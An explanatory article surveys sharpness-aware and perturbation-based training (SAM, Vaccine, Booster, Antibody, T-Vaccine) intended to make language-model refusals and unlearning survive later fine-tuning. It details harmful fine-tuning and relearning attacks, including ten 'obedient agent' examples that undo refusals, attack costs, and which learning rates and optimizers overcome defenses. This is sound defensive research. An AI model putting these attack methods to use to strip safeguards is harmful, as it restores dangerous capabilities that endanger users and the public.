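# Sharpness-aware and perturbation-based training to make language-model safety survive later fine-tuning

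## What happens to safety training when a model is trained further, and what does "flat" mean?

Sharpness-aware and perturbation-based safety training are methods for making a language model's safeguards survive later changes to the model. A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, and anyone who trains the model again changes them, so safeguards that exist only in the weights can wear away. These methods disturb the weights or the network's internal activations during safety training. The aim is to reach weights where small later changes do little damage. Many of the methods borrow from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Google researchers published in 2020 as a way to improve a model's accuracy on data it has not seen.

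### Safety alignment, fine-tuning and unlearning

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Safety alignment is later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with others. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, including refusals of harmful prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from people's judgments about which answers are better.

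Fine-tuning in general means further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that is now very common. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The layer then computes with

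W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. After training, the user can add BA into W₀ and run the result like any other model. Because the model computes its answers with the sum of W₀ and BA, its behavior can change even though W₀ is frozen during training.

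Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a finished model. The developer picks a "forget" set of examples to suppress and a "retain" set to preserve, then minimizes a weighted sum of one loss for each set. An unlearned model should no longer have the dangerous knowledge that an aligned model has but declines to use. In practice, the difference can be small. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available chat model. After they trained it for a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, it again gave harmful answers much like those of the original model. This kind of further training is called a relearning attack, and they propose sharpness-aware unlearning as a remedy.

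### How little training it takes

Refusals are about as easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share that received a 5.

Some of their training sets paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Another contained ten hand-written conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. Others were Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Three years later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the test with harmless data on newer models, using only 100 Alpaca examples.

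| Model | Further training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% | 87.3% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
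| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |

The starting rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. The two papers also used different judges, so the rates in the upper and lower rows are not exactly comparable.

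The attack with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. Filtering the training data has limits, since none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the "obedient agent" conversations. Adding refusals to the training data helped more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 91.8% after training on 100 harmful examples, but only to 23.0% when the data also included 100 safe examples. On harmless data, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, which Qi and colleagues attributed to larger and less stable weight updates.

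More ordinary safety training may not keep a model safe through later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on extra refusals until it answered none of the harmful test prompts. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the version that had seen 256 extra safety examples answered 85.7% of those prompts unsafely, and the version that had seen about 10,000 answered 59.6%. A perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of the score afterwards. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, also found that purely harmless samples can compromise the alignment of instruction-tuned models.

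### Who controls the training

Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can access the training data, the weights, the LoRA-style adapters that people share online, or a company's fine-tuning interface. For the defenses discussed here, the most important distinctions are who runs the later training and whether anyone means harm, which together give three settings.

In harmless fine-tuning, a company adapts a model to its own task with clean data, on its own machines or through a provider, and there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of developers who build a chatbot for high school students, trust the model's original alignment, and take no safety precautions of their own.

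Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always damage safety. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an aligned Llama2-7B on 1,000 clean examples from SST2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and only 1.3% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful afterwards. That experiment used a different model, dataset and learning rate from the Alpaca experiments, so comparing them does not show what caused the difference. It also used LoRA, which may well account for part of the gap. When Guo and colleagues switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA on the same 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1's rate of unsafe answers fell from 75.4% to 2.4%, although it reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples.

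In provider-run fine-tuning, customers supply data and the company that holds the weights trains the model, so customers have little control over the procedure. On OpenAI's service in 2023, Qi and colleagues could choose only the number of passes over the data. A malicious customer can still hide harmful examples among ordinary ones, and Huang and colleagues assume that the provider cannot separate the two. Their default test uses 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

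Without a special defense, the share of harmful answers in Huang and colleagues' SST2 experiment rose from 1.3% with clean data to 21.9% with 5% harmful data, 33.7% with 10% and 61.7% with 20%. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed between 91% and 94% at each of these levels of harmful data, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would not notice the problem. The provider can step in before, during or after the customer's training. Huang and colleagues prefer to act before, because the developer then does the extra computation only once, whereas the other measures add computation to every customer's job.

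In the open-weight setting, anyone can download the weights and train them. An attacker chooses the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and whether to use LoRA or full fine-tuning, and the developer can do nothing to stop them after release. This setting matters more as open models improve. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

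The settings differ in the attack budget, meaning the steps, examples, learning rates and computation an attacker can use. Tamper resistance is the budget needed to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. A defense that withstands 100 harmful examples at a small learning rate could be useful to a provider, which chooses the learning rate, but nearly worthless on released weights. For released weights, stress tests with many kinds of attack are more relevant evidence.

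### How researchers measure the damage

Harmful score (HS) is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as harmful. The prompts usually come from a dataset introduced in *BeaverTails* (2023). *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes the dataset as containing prompts designed to provoke bad behavior and separate human preferences for the helpfulness and harmlessness of the answers. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 prompts from its test set and the moderation model that the dataset's creators built.

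Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely, according to a judge that is normally another language model. Guo and colleagues compute it on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 prompts from the 2023 experiments. HEx-PHI has 30 prompts for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, including malware, fraud and political campaigning.

HS and ASR are meant to measure the same thing, but a 30% HS is not equivalent to a 30% ASR, because the prompts, the judges and the threshold for counting an answer as harmful differ. Comparisons between defenses are safest within one paper, where all of them are evaluated on the same test.

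For unlearning, the usual measure is unlearning effectiveness (UE), which Fan and colleagues define as one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%, so complete removal of this knowledge gives a UE of about 0.75 rather than 1.

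A model that produces gibberish also produces no usable harmful answers, so these numbers should be read alongside measures of what the model can still do. Fine-tuning accuracy is the model's score on the task the customer trained it for, such as classifying film reviews. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, tests whether general knowledge has survived. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples left Llama-3.1 with an ASR of 71.2% and lowered its MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The resulting model no longer refuses most harmful requests, but it has also lost much of the knowledge that would make its harmful answers useful.

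### Gradient, Hessian and sharpness

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the model's error on a dataset. For a fixed dataset, the loss is a function L(w) of the model's weights w. Researchers often picture this function as a landscape, where the weights give the position and the loss gives the height. Each dataset has its own landscape over the same weights, so a model can have a low loss on one dataset and a high loss on another.

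The gradient, g, lists the slope of the loss along each weight. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and basic gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly those slopes change. Along a direction v of length one, the curvature is vᵀHv. A large value means the loss forms a steep-sided valley along v, and a value near zero means the loss is level or slopes evenly.

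Together they give an estimate of what happens to the loss when something moves the weights by a small amount δ:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The middle term is the effect of the slope, which grows in proportion to the size of the move, and the last term is the effect of curvature, which grows with the square of that size. For example, a toy model with two weights, a and b, might have the loss ½(100a² + b²). At its minimum, a = b = 0, the gradient is zero, so only curvature matters. Moving a by 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by the same amount raises it by 0.005. The increase in loss therefore depends heavily on the direction of the move as well as its size.

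Sharpness measures the worst case. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define it as the largest increase in the loss that any change within a radius ρ (rho) can cause:

sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the ordinary length of δ. At a minimum, the sharpness is roughly ½ρ² times the largest curvature in H. Away from a minimum and for a small radius, it is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so a constant slope counts as sharp even though it has no curvature. A flat region here is one where the sharpness is low. Fine-tuning is a change δ to the weights, and as long as it stays within the radius, it cannot raise the loss by more than the sharpness.

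### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

minimize over w the maximum of L(w + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Foret and colleagues add a standard penalty on large weights. Finding the true maximum at every step would be far too slow, so they keep only the slope term of the expansion above. The worst move is then the one that goes straight uphill for the full distance allowed:

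δ = ρ g / ‖g‖

At each training step, the algorithm computes the gradient at the current weights, shifts the weights by δ to increase the loss, and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using the second gradient. Computing two gradients per step instead of one roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

The toy loss shows why this favors flat regions. At a = 0.01 and b = 1 the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training changes both weights equally. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first moves uphill to about (0.08, 1.07), where the gradient is about (8.1, 1.1). The update then mainly changes a, the direction in which the valley is steep. The single uphill step is a shortcut that misses the worst point within the radius. It reaches a loss of about 0.90, compared with about 1.11 at the worst point, because it moves as far along b, where the loss rises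 slowly, as along a.

The exact derivative of this procedure involves the Hessian, because δ depends on the gradient. Foret and colleagues drop the Hessian terms for speed, and in an initial experiment, including them made the results worse. Their evidence for SAM comes mostly from image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAM cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. Their experiments did not involve refusals or attackers.

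Foret and colleagues found that a radius of 0.05 was a solid default for their image models. The 2023 attack experiments trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has about seven billion weights, at a learning rate of 0.00005 with AdamW, an optimizer whose first step can move nearly every weight by about the learning rate. By a rough calculation, that step can move the model a distance of about 4, some 80 times the default radius. A defender can choose a larger radius, but the guarantee that sharpness offers covers only changes within it.

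Raw distance is also an imperfect measure. In many networks, tripling the weights that lead into a unit and dividing those that lead out of it by three leaves every output the same but changes the measured sharpness. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by scaling the radius to the size of the weights, so that larger weights may move further. In its image-classification tests, the correction raised the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance from 0.17 to 0.64.

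## Which loss should be flat, and what would that buy?

SAM flattens the loss that training minimizes. Safety researchers can choose from at least three losses, all functions of the same weights. The alignment loss is low when the model refuses harmful requests, the forget loss is low when unlearning has suppressed the unwanted knowledge, and the harmful loss is low when the model readily produces harmful answers. Researchers have tried to flatten each one, and the choice affects what an attacker has to overcome.

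### Flattening the alignment loss or the forget loss

A model with a flat, low alignment loss refuses harmful requests at its current weights and keeps refusing at nearby ones. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, survey fifteen defenses and write the common form of this approach as

minimize over w: max L_align(w + δ) + λ L_c(w), over all δ in Δ

Here L_align is the alignment loss, L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks, λ sets how much those tasks count, and Δ is the set of disturbances the defender trains against. This is SAM's objective with an added term for usefulness. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) disturbs the hidden states, the numbers each layer passes to the next, instead of the weights.

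Flattening the forget loss applies the same idea to unlearning. Fan and colleagues proposed NPO+SAM, which combines SAM with negative preference optimization (NPO), a loss that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. If this works, a relearning attack has to move the weights further before the knowledge returns.

### Flattening the harmful loss

An attacker who trains on harmful examples follows the gradient of the harmful loss downhill. If that loss is high and nearly level around the released weights, the gradient is small and gives the attacker little to follow. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, define the relevant sharpness as

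harmful sharpness = L_harm(w) − min L_harm(w + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

This version measures how far the loss can fall within the radius, whereas SAM's sharpness measures how far it can rise, because the attacker wants to lower the loss. For a small radius ρ, both are roughly ρ times the length of the gradient.

Low harmful sharpness does not by itself make a model safe, because a model that already answers every harmful request could also have a flat harmful loss, at a low level. Nguyen and colleagues therefore minimize the alignment loss at the same time, which keeps harmful answers unlikely. Flattening the harmful loss may also lower its starting value. Huang and colleagues tested Booster, a defense that penalizes the fall in harmful loss after one simulated attack step, and found that the model's harmful loss started lower than that of a model given ordinary safety training. During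 fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the Booster model's harmful loss fell more slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was well above the ordinary model's.

Training a model to refuse more confidently does not flatten the harmful loss. Suppose that a model has only two possible answers to a harmful prompt, a refusal with probability p and a harmful answer with probability 1 − p. Let z be the log-odds of refusing, ln(p / (1 − p)). The two losses and their slopes along z are:

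alignment loss = −ln p, with slope −(1 − p)

harmful loss = −ln(1 − p), with slope p

At p = 0.99, the alignment loss has a slope of −0.01, while the harmful loss has a slope of 0.99. As refusals become more confident, the alignment loss gets flatter and the slope of the harmful loss approaches 1. Both losses have the same curvature along z, p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 here. They would therefore look equally flat under a measure that uses only the Hessian, even though the harmful loss gives the attacker a steep slope to descend.

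To flatten the harmful loss while the model still refuses, training has to make z less sensitive to changes in the weights. Measurements by Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this. After ordinary safety training, harmful examples still had larger gradients than harmless ones. After training with their flatness term, the gradients on harmful examples were smaller than before and smaller than those on harmless examples.

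In unlearning, whether flattening the forget loss also flattens the relearning attacker's loss depends on which forget loss is used. Some methods use the negative of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set. Its gradient is the same size as the gradient of the attacker's loss, so flattening one flattens the other. NPO's loss levels off as the unwanted answers become less likely, so it can be flat while the attacker's loss is still steep.

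### Distance and speed

A flat alignment loss or forget loss lengthens the distance to failure, and a flat harmful loss slows the attacker's travel. A model with a single weight w makes the difference concrete. Let its alignment loss be ½aw², where a is the curvature, and suppose that the safeguard fails when this loss reaches 0.5. The model starts at w = 0, and each attack step moves w by the learning rate η times a constant harmful gradient g. Failure happens at w = 1/√a, so the number of steps is

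steps to failure = 1 / (η g √a)

With η = 0.01, a = 100 and g = 1, failure occurs at w = 0.1 and each step covers 0.01, so the attack takes 10 steps. Flattening the alignment loss to a = 1 moves the point of failure to w = 1, so the attack takes 100 steps. It also takes 100 steps if the defender leaves a at 100 but cuts the harmful gradient to g = 0.1, because each step then covers only 0.001. In either case, an attacker who raises the learning rate tenfold needs only 10 steps again.

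Halving the harmful gradient doubles the number of steps, but because of the square root, the curvature has to fall to a quarter of its value to do the same. Reducing both multiplies the gains, so a = 1 and g = 0.1 together would give 1,000 steps.

Experiments that combine the two aims have found smaller benefits. When Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine and Booster, using 500 alignment examples, the harmful score averaged 41.2% across attacks of several sizes, compared with 45.1% for Booster alone and 62.1% for Vaccine alone. Akram (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built a similar combination, VaccineBooster. It had the best score for harmful content on OpenAI's moderation tool, but the Booster-only version kept the highest refusal rate after the attack, 50%. The two aims may overlap in a real model, where the same weights determine both the alignment loss and the harmful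 gradient.

The constant gradient in the example is also a simplification. Zloczower and colleagues illustrate one way that a flat harmful loss could fail. The released model could start in a nearly level region, where the attack makes little progress, and then reach a steeper region with continued training, where the harmful loss drops. They present this as a possible mechanism that may not apply to every defense. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates, so they add a second defense that operates during the customer's fine-tuning. Even with both defenses, their method weakened at high learning rates. Its harmful score began to rise markedly at 0.0001, ten times the rate in their standard test.

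*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that simply flattening a loss is unlikely to work, because it lets an attacker raise the learning rate while keeping training stable. The exception is when the loss is still steep in other directions, since a larger learning rate then makes training diverge. The paper's own defense raises curvature instead.

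We can limit the attacker's learning rate in the example by adding a second weight, u, which contributes 50u² to the attacker's loss. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − 100η at every step, so it diverges when η is above 0.02. The attacker can at most double the original learning rate, so the model with the reduced harmful gradient lasts at least 50 steps.

A provider controls the learning rate, so it could benefit from either increasing the distance the weights must move before safety fails or slowing their movement, while an attacker who holds the weights can eventually overcome both. Harmless fine-tuning takes its gradient from harmless data, so a small gradient on harmful data does not shorten the steps. A flat alignment loss is more relevant in that case because it limits the damage from any small change in the weights, whatever data caused it.

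### Optimizers that rescale the gradient

In plain gradient descent, a gradient one tenth the size produces a step one tenth as long. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or its close relative AdamW, which adjust each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient. Apart from some corrections, each weight moves by

η m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at g, then m equals g and √v equals the size of g. The two cancel, and the step has a length of about η however small g is.

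Adam removes the benefit of the smaller harmful gradient in the one-weight example. With a learning rate of 0.01, failure takes about 10 steps whether g is 1 or 0.1. Flattening the alignment loss to a = 1 still gives 100 steps, because Adam doesn't change how far the weight must move before safety fails. By this reasoning, a small harmful gradient alone may not slow an attacker who uses Adam.

There are reasons to expect less complete cancellation in a real model:

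- The constant ε limits how much Adam can enlarge a small gradient. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), which concerns robustness to adversarial inputs, notes that a large enough ε prevents excessive amplification, but that the usual value is only 0.00000001. In a model with seven billion weights, a gradient of total length 0.001 spread evenly would be about that small at each weight. An attacker with the weights can lower ε, and a provider can raise it.
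- Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch. If a customer mixes a few harmful examples into ordinary data, the ordinary examples largely determine v, and a small harmful gradient stays small in comparison. Purely harmful data removes this protection.
- The size of v also reflects random variation between batches. When the average harmful gradient is small compared with that variation, m is small compared with √v, and the steps in the harmful direction stay short.
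- Adam treats each weight separately. A flat direction may involve many weights that also take part in steep directions, and rescaling them one at a time does not undo the difference.

The available experiments test this argument only indirectly. The attacks in the Booster and Antibody papers used AdamW, and both defenses lowered the harmful score, so rescaling did not cancel their benefit in those tests. Their attack data mixed harmful examples with a larger number of ordinary ones. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defenses, including Booster, using AdamW on harmful examples alone, and every defended model became more harmful. They did not repeat the attack with plain gradient descent, so the result does not show how much of the damage came from rescaling.

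AdamW does not always overcome a small gradient. Rosati and colleagues ran relearning attacks on models that had undergone several kinds of unlearning and related defenses. At the start of the attacks, the harmful gradients were often larger than the original model's, which does not fit the idea that a defended model begins on a plateau. In some runs where the defense held, the gradients later became small and the loss stopped changing, even though AdamW was the default optimizer.

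One of these defenses was RepNoise, which trains a model's hidden states on harmful inputs to resemble random noise. At a learning rate of 0.000001, AdamW left the RepNoise model below 47% on the biology questions in WMDP after 510 steps, while an undefended model passed 60% in roughly 100. At the same learning rate, AdaHessian, an optimizer that adjusts its steps using estimates of curvature, brought a RepNoise model past 60% in about 65 steps. Another optimizer, Muon, was much less effective. AdamW passed 60% in 40 steps when the learning rate was five times higher, so the attacker did not need a special optimizer. Rosati and colleagues also observe that many language models fail to learn at rates below 0.000001 with either plain gradient descent or Adam, so the slowest runs may have been slow partly because their updates were too small to have much effect.

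AdamW is still a sensible default optimizer for testing a defense. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for stress-testing safeguards, added plain stochastic gradient descent and AdaFactor to its search for strong LoRA attacks. Adding them produced no stronger attacks, and the best attacks still used AdamW.

### The main methods compared

Zloczower and colleagues group defenses by how they represent a future attacker, which puts Vaccine with NPO+SAM and Booster with methods that simulate longer attacks. The table below groups them by the loss they flatten, which is not always clear from a method's motivation. For example, Huang and colleagues introduced Booster as a way to weaken a simulated attack, but Nguyen and colleagues show that Booster's update is a special case of their own update for flattening the harmful loss, with a constant weight on the flatness term.

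T-Vaccine is a variant of Vaccine that perturbs fewer layers. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) gives more weight to the group of safety examples on which the model does worse. LoX (low-rank extrapolation) strengthens the main directions of the weight change that safety alignment produced, without further training. TAR trains against simulated multi-step attacks, and its objective for preserving refusals does not necessarily flatten the harmful loss.

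| Method | Loss flattened | What the method disturbs | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Alignment loss | Hidden states in every layer | Safety alignment |
| T-Vaccine | Alignment loss | Hidden states in selected layers | Safety alignment |
| VAA | Alignment loss | Weights | Safety alignment |
| LoX | Alignment loss | Nothing; it extends an earlier weight change | After safety alignment |
| NPO+SAM | Forget loss | Weights | Unlearning |
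| Booster | Harmful loss | Weights, with one simulated harmful step | Safety alignment |
| Antibody | Harmful loss | Weights, with one simulated harmful step | Safety alignment, with a further defense during the customer's fine-tuning |
| VaccineBooster | Alignment loss and harmful loss | Hidden states and weights | Safety alignment |
| TAR | Not necessarily any | Weights, with simulated attacks of several steps | After an initial safeguard |

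## Does training against disturbed hidden states protect refusals?

Vaccine disturbs a model's hidden states while the model learns to answer harmful requests safely, so that it will still answer them safely after later fine-tuning shifts those states. It was one of the first defenses against harmful fine-tuning. Its original tests showed modest gains and a follow-up paper reported larger ones, but a re-test in 2026 found almost no gain on average.

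### Harmful fine-tuning shifts hidden states

Huang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B to give safe answers to harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with different shares of harmful examples. Afterwards they ran the original safety examples through the model and measured how far the output of each attention layer had moved. They call this movement harmful embedding drift, and it was larger when more of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The drift began to grow quickly around step 1,000 of fine-tuning, and the alignment loss began to rise around step 1,500.

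They attribute the loss of safety to this drift. The two do occur together, but almost any weight change that alters a model's answers also alters its hidden states, so drift would probably appear whatever the cause.

The link between weights and drift is simple for one layer. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW. The new output is

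(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The drift is the last term, ΔWx. A developer cannot know ΔW in advance, because it depends on data the customer has not yet supplied. Vaccine therefore trains the model to tolerate the most damaging drift within a size limit.

### How Vaccine trains the model

The objective has the same form as SAM's, with hidden states in place of weights:

minimize over w: max L_align(w, ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

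The disturbance ε consists of shifts ε₁ to ε_K, one added to the output of each of the model's K layers. The radius ρ limits their combined length.

Each training step takes two passes through the model. In the first, the algorithm runs a batch of safety examples and computes the gradient g_l of the alignment loss with respect to the output of each layer l. As in SAM, it keeps only the slope terms, which makes the worst shift

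ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_K)‖

The denominator is the length of the vector formed by joining all the layers' gradients, so the layers that affect the loss most receive the largest shifts. In a model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the joint length is 5, and ρ = 2 gives shifts of 1.2 and 1.6.

In the second pass, the algorithm runs the same batch with these shifts added to push the model away from the safe answers. It then updates the weights using the gradient of the resulting higher loss. The shifts are used only during training, so the finished model runs normally.

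The direction of the shift matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced Vaccine's shift with a moderate amount of random noise, the harmful score was 56.0% and accuracy on the film reviews fell to 73.8%. Vaccine with ρ = 2 had a harmful score of 49.0% and an accuracy of 93.6%. Huang and colleagues also mention latent adversarial training, which optimizes the same objective but searches for the worst shift in several steps and aims to remove harmful behavior after an attack.

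### Disturbing hidden states and disturbing weights

For a single input, the two kinds of disturbance are interchangeable. A weight change can produce any desired shift ε in a layer's output for an input x:

ΔW = ε xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Adding the matrix εxᵀ / ‖x‖² to a layer's weights shifts its output on input x by ε. This matrix has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA adapter could represent it. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖ε‖ / ‖x‖, and no smaller change produces the same shift. If a model gives the safe answer to x under every shift of one layer's output up to length ρ, it therefore also gives the safe answer under any change to that layer's matrix up to size ρ / ‖x‖. With ρ = 2 and an input of length 50, that limit is 0.04.

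The equivalence fails with many inputs, because the same weight change applies to all of them. If a layer takes two numbers as input, and a weight change shifts its output by ε for (1, 0) and by ε′ for (0, 1), that change must shift the output for (1, 1) by ε + ε′. Vaccine, by contrast, can give each example in a batch its own worst shift, because the gradient with respect to the hidden states has separate entries for each example.

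In Llama2-7B, the hidden state for each token has 4,096 numbers, and a few thousand safety examples contain many more tokens than that, so no single ΔW could produce an arbitrary shift for every token. LoRA restricts the shifts further. With rank 8, the shifts that an adapter adds at a given matrix are all combinations of the same eight directions, whatever the input. Vaccine therefore trains against many combinations of shifts that fine-tuning could never cause, which may waste some of the model's capacity.

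Vaccine also leaves out some of what fine-tuning does. A weight change affects every prompt, including harmful ones unlike those in the safety data. An attacker's training lowers the harmful loss, and the resulting shifts in hidden states may not point in the direction that raises the alignment loss fastest. The real drift can also exceed ρ. Robustness to disturbed hidden states and robustness to disturbed weights therefore don't imply each other, and how much of the first carries over to the second has to be measured experimentally.

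### The original results

Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine on Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and the smaller OPT-2.7B. For safety training they used 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails. They then simulated a customer's fine-tuning, usually on 1,000 examples, with LoRA of rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The results for Llama2-7B on film reviews were:

| Harmful share of customer's data | Harmful score, ordinary safety training | Harmful score, Vaccine |
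|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score at every level of harmful data, by 6.8 points on average, but also lowered accuracy on the reviews by about one point. The reduction in harmful score was largest at 5% harmful data and fell to 3.4 points at 20%. Across customer tasks, it ranged from 3.4 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to 13.8 points on open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval.

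The scores are high even in the top row, where the customer's data is harmless. Before any customer fine-tuning, the moderation model already flagged 43.8% of the Vaccine model's answers. The experiment therefore began with a poorly aligned model, and fine-tuning with 10% harmful data raised that share by only 4.4 points. Some of the answers that the moderation model counted as harmless were also not refusals. When asked for the scariest way to discipline a pet dog, the Vaccine model recommended praise and treats. These results provide little evidence about whether Vaccine preserves firm refusals in a well-aligned model.

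The choice of ρ also had a puzzling effect. Huang and colleagues measured the alignment loss at the end of the customer's fine-tuning, along with the harmful score on new prompts:

| ρ | Alignment loss after fine-tuning | Harmful score | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0437 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 56.8% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.0065 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
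| 5 | 0.0071 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 cut the final alignment loss to about a sixth, so the training achieved its objective, but the harmful score did not change. It fell only at larger values of ρ, where the alignment loss hardly improved further. A low loss on the safety examples was evidently not enough to keep the model safe on other harmful prompts.

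Vaccine roughly doubled the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on Llama2-7B, and added about 0.1 GB of memory. A faster variant disturbs the hidden states only occasionally. With one disturbed step in every 100, it took 2% longer than ordinary training and had a harmful score of 51.0%, compared with 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for ordinary training.

Disturbing one step in every 10,000 still gave 53.2%. Safety training lasted about 20,000 steps, so only about two were disturbed. Two steps seem unlikely to produce more than half of Vaccine's benefit. Random variation between runs is a more likely explanation, but the paper has no error bars to show how large that variation was.

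### Disturbing only some layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), including Vaccine's lead author, Huang, tested in *Targeted Vaccine* whether every layer needs a disturbance. They applied Vaccine to the first layers of Llama2-7B and varied how many they disturbed. The harmful score after an attack was 14.6% with about 20 of the 32 layers disturbed and 23.8% with all 32. The last ten or so layers also had small gradients on harmful examples, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size without trying every combination.

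Their method, T-Vaccine, uses a small set of harmful prompts with harmful answers, 200 in the main tests. Every 200 steps, it measures the length s_l of the harmful loss's gradient at each layer's output and sets the probability of choosing that layer to

p_l = s_l / (s₁ + … + s_K)

At each step it uses these probabilities to draw a few layers at random, eight by default. It then runs Vaccine's two passes, but disturbs and trains only the chosen layers. The others stay frozen for that step, so training does not have to store their gradients and optimizer data.

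Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama2-7B, again with film reviews as the customer's task:

| Harmful share of customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |
| Average harmful score | 39.5% | 28.0% | 19.8% |
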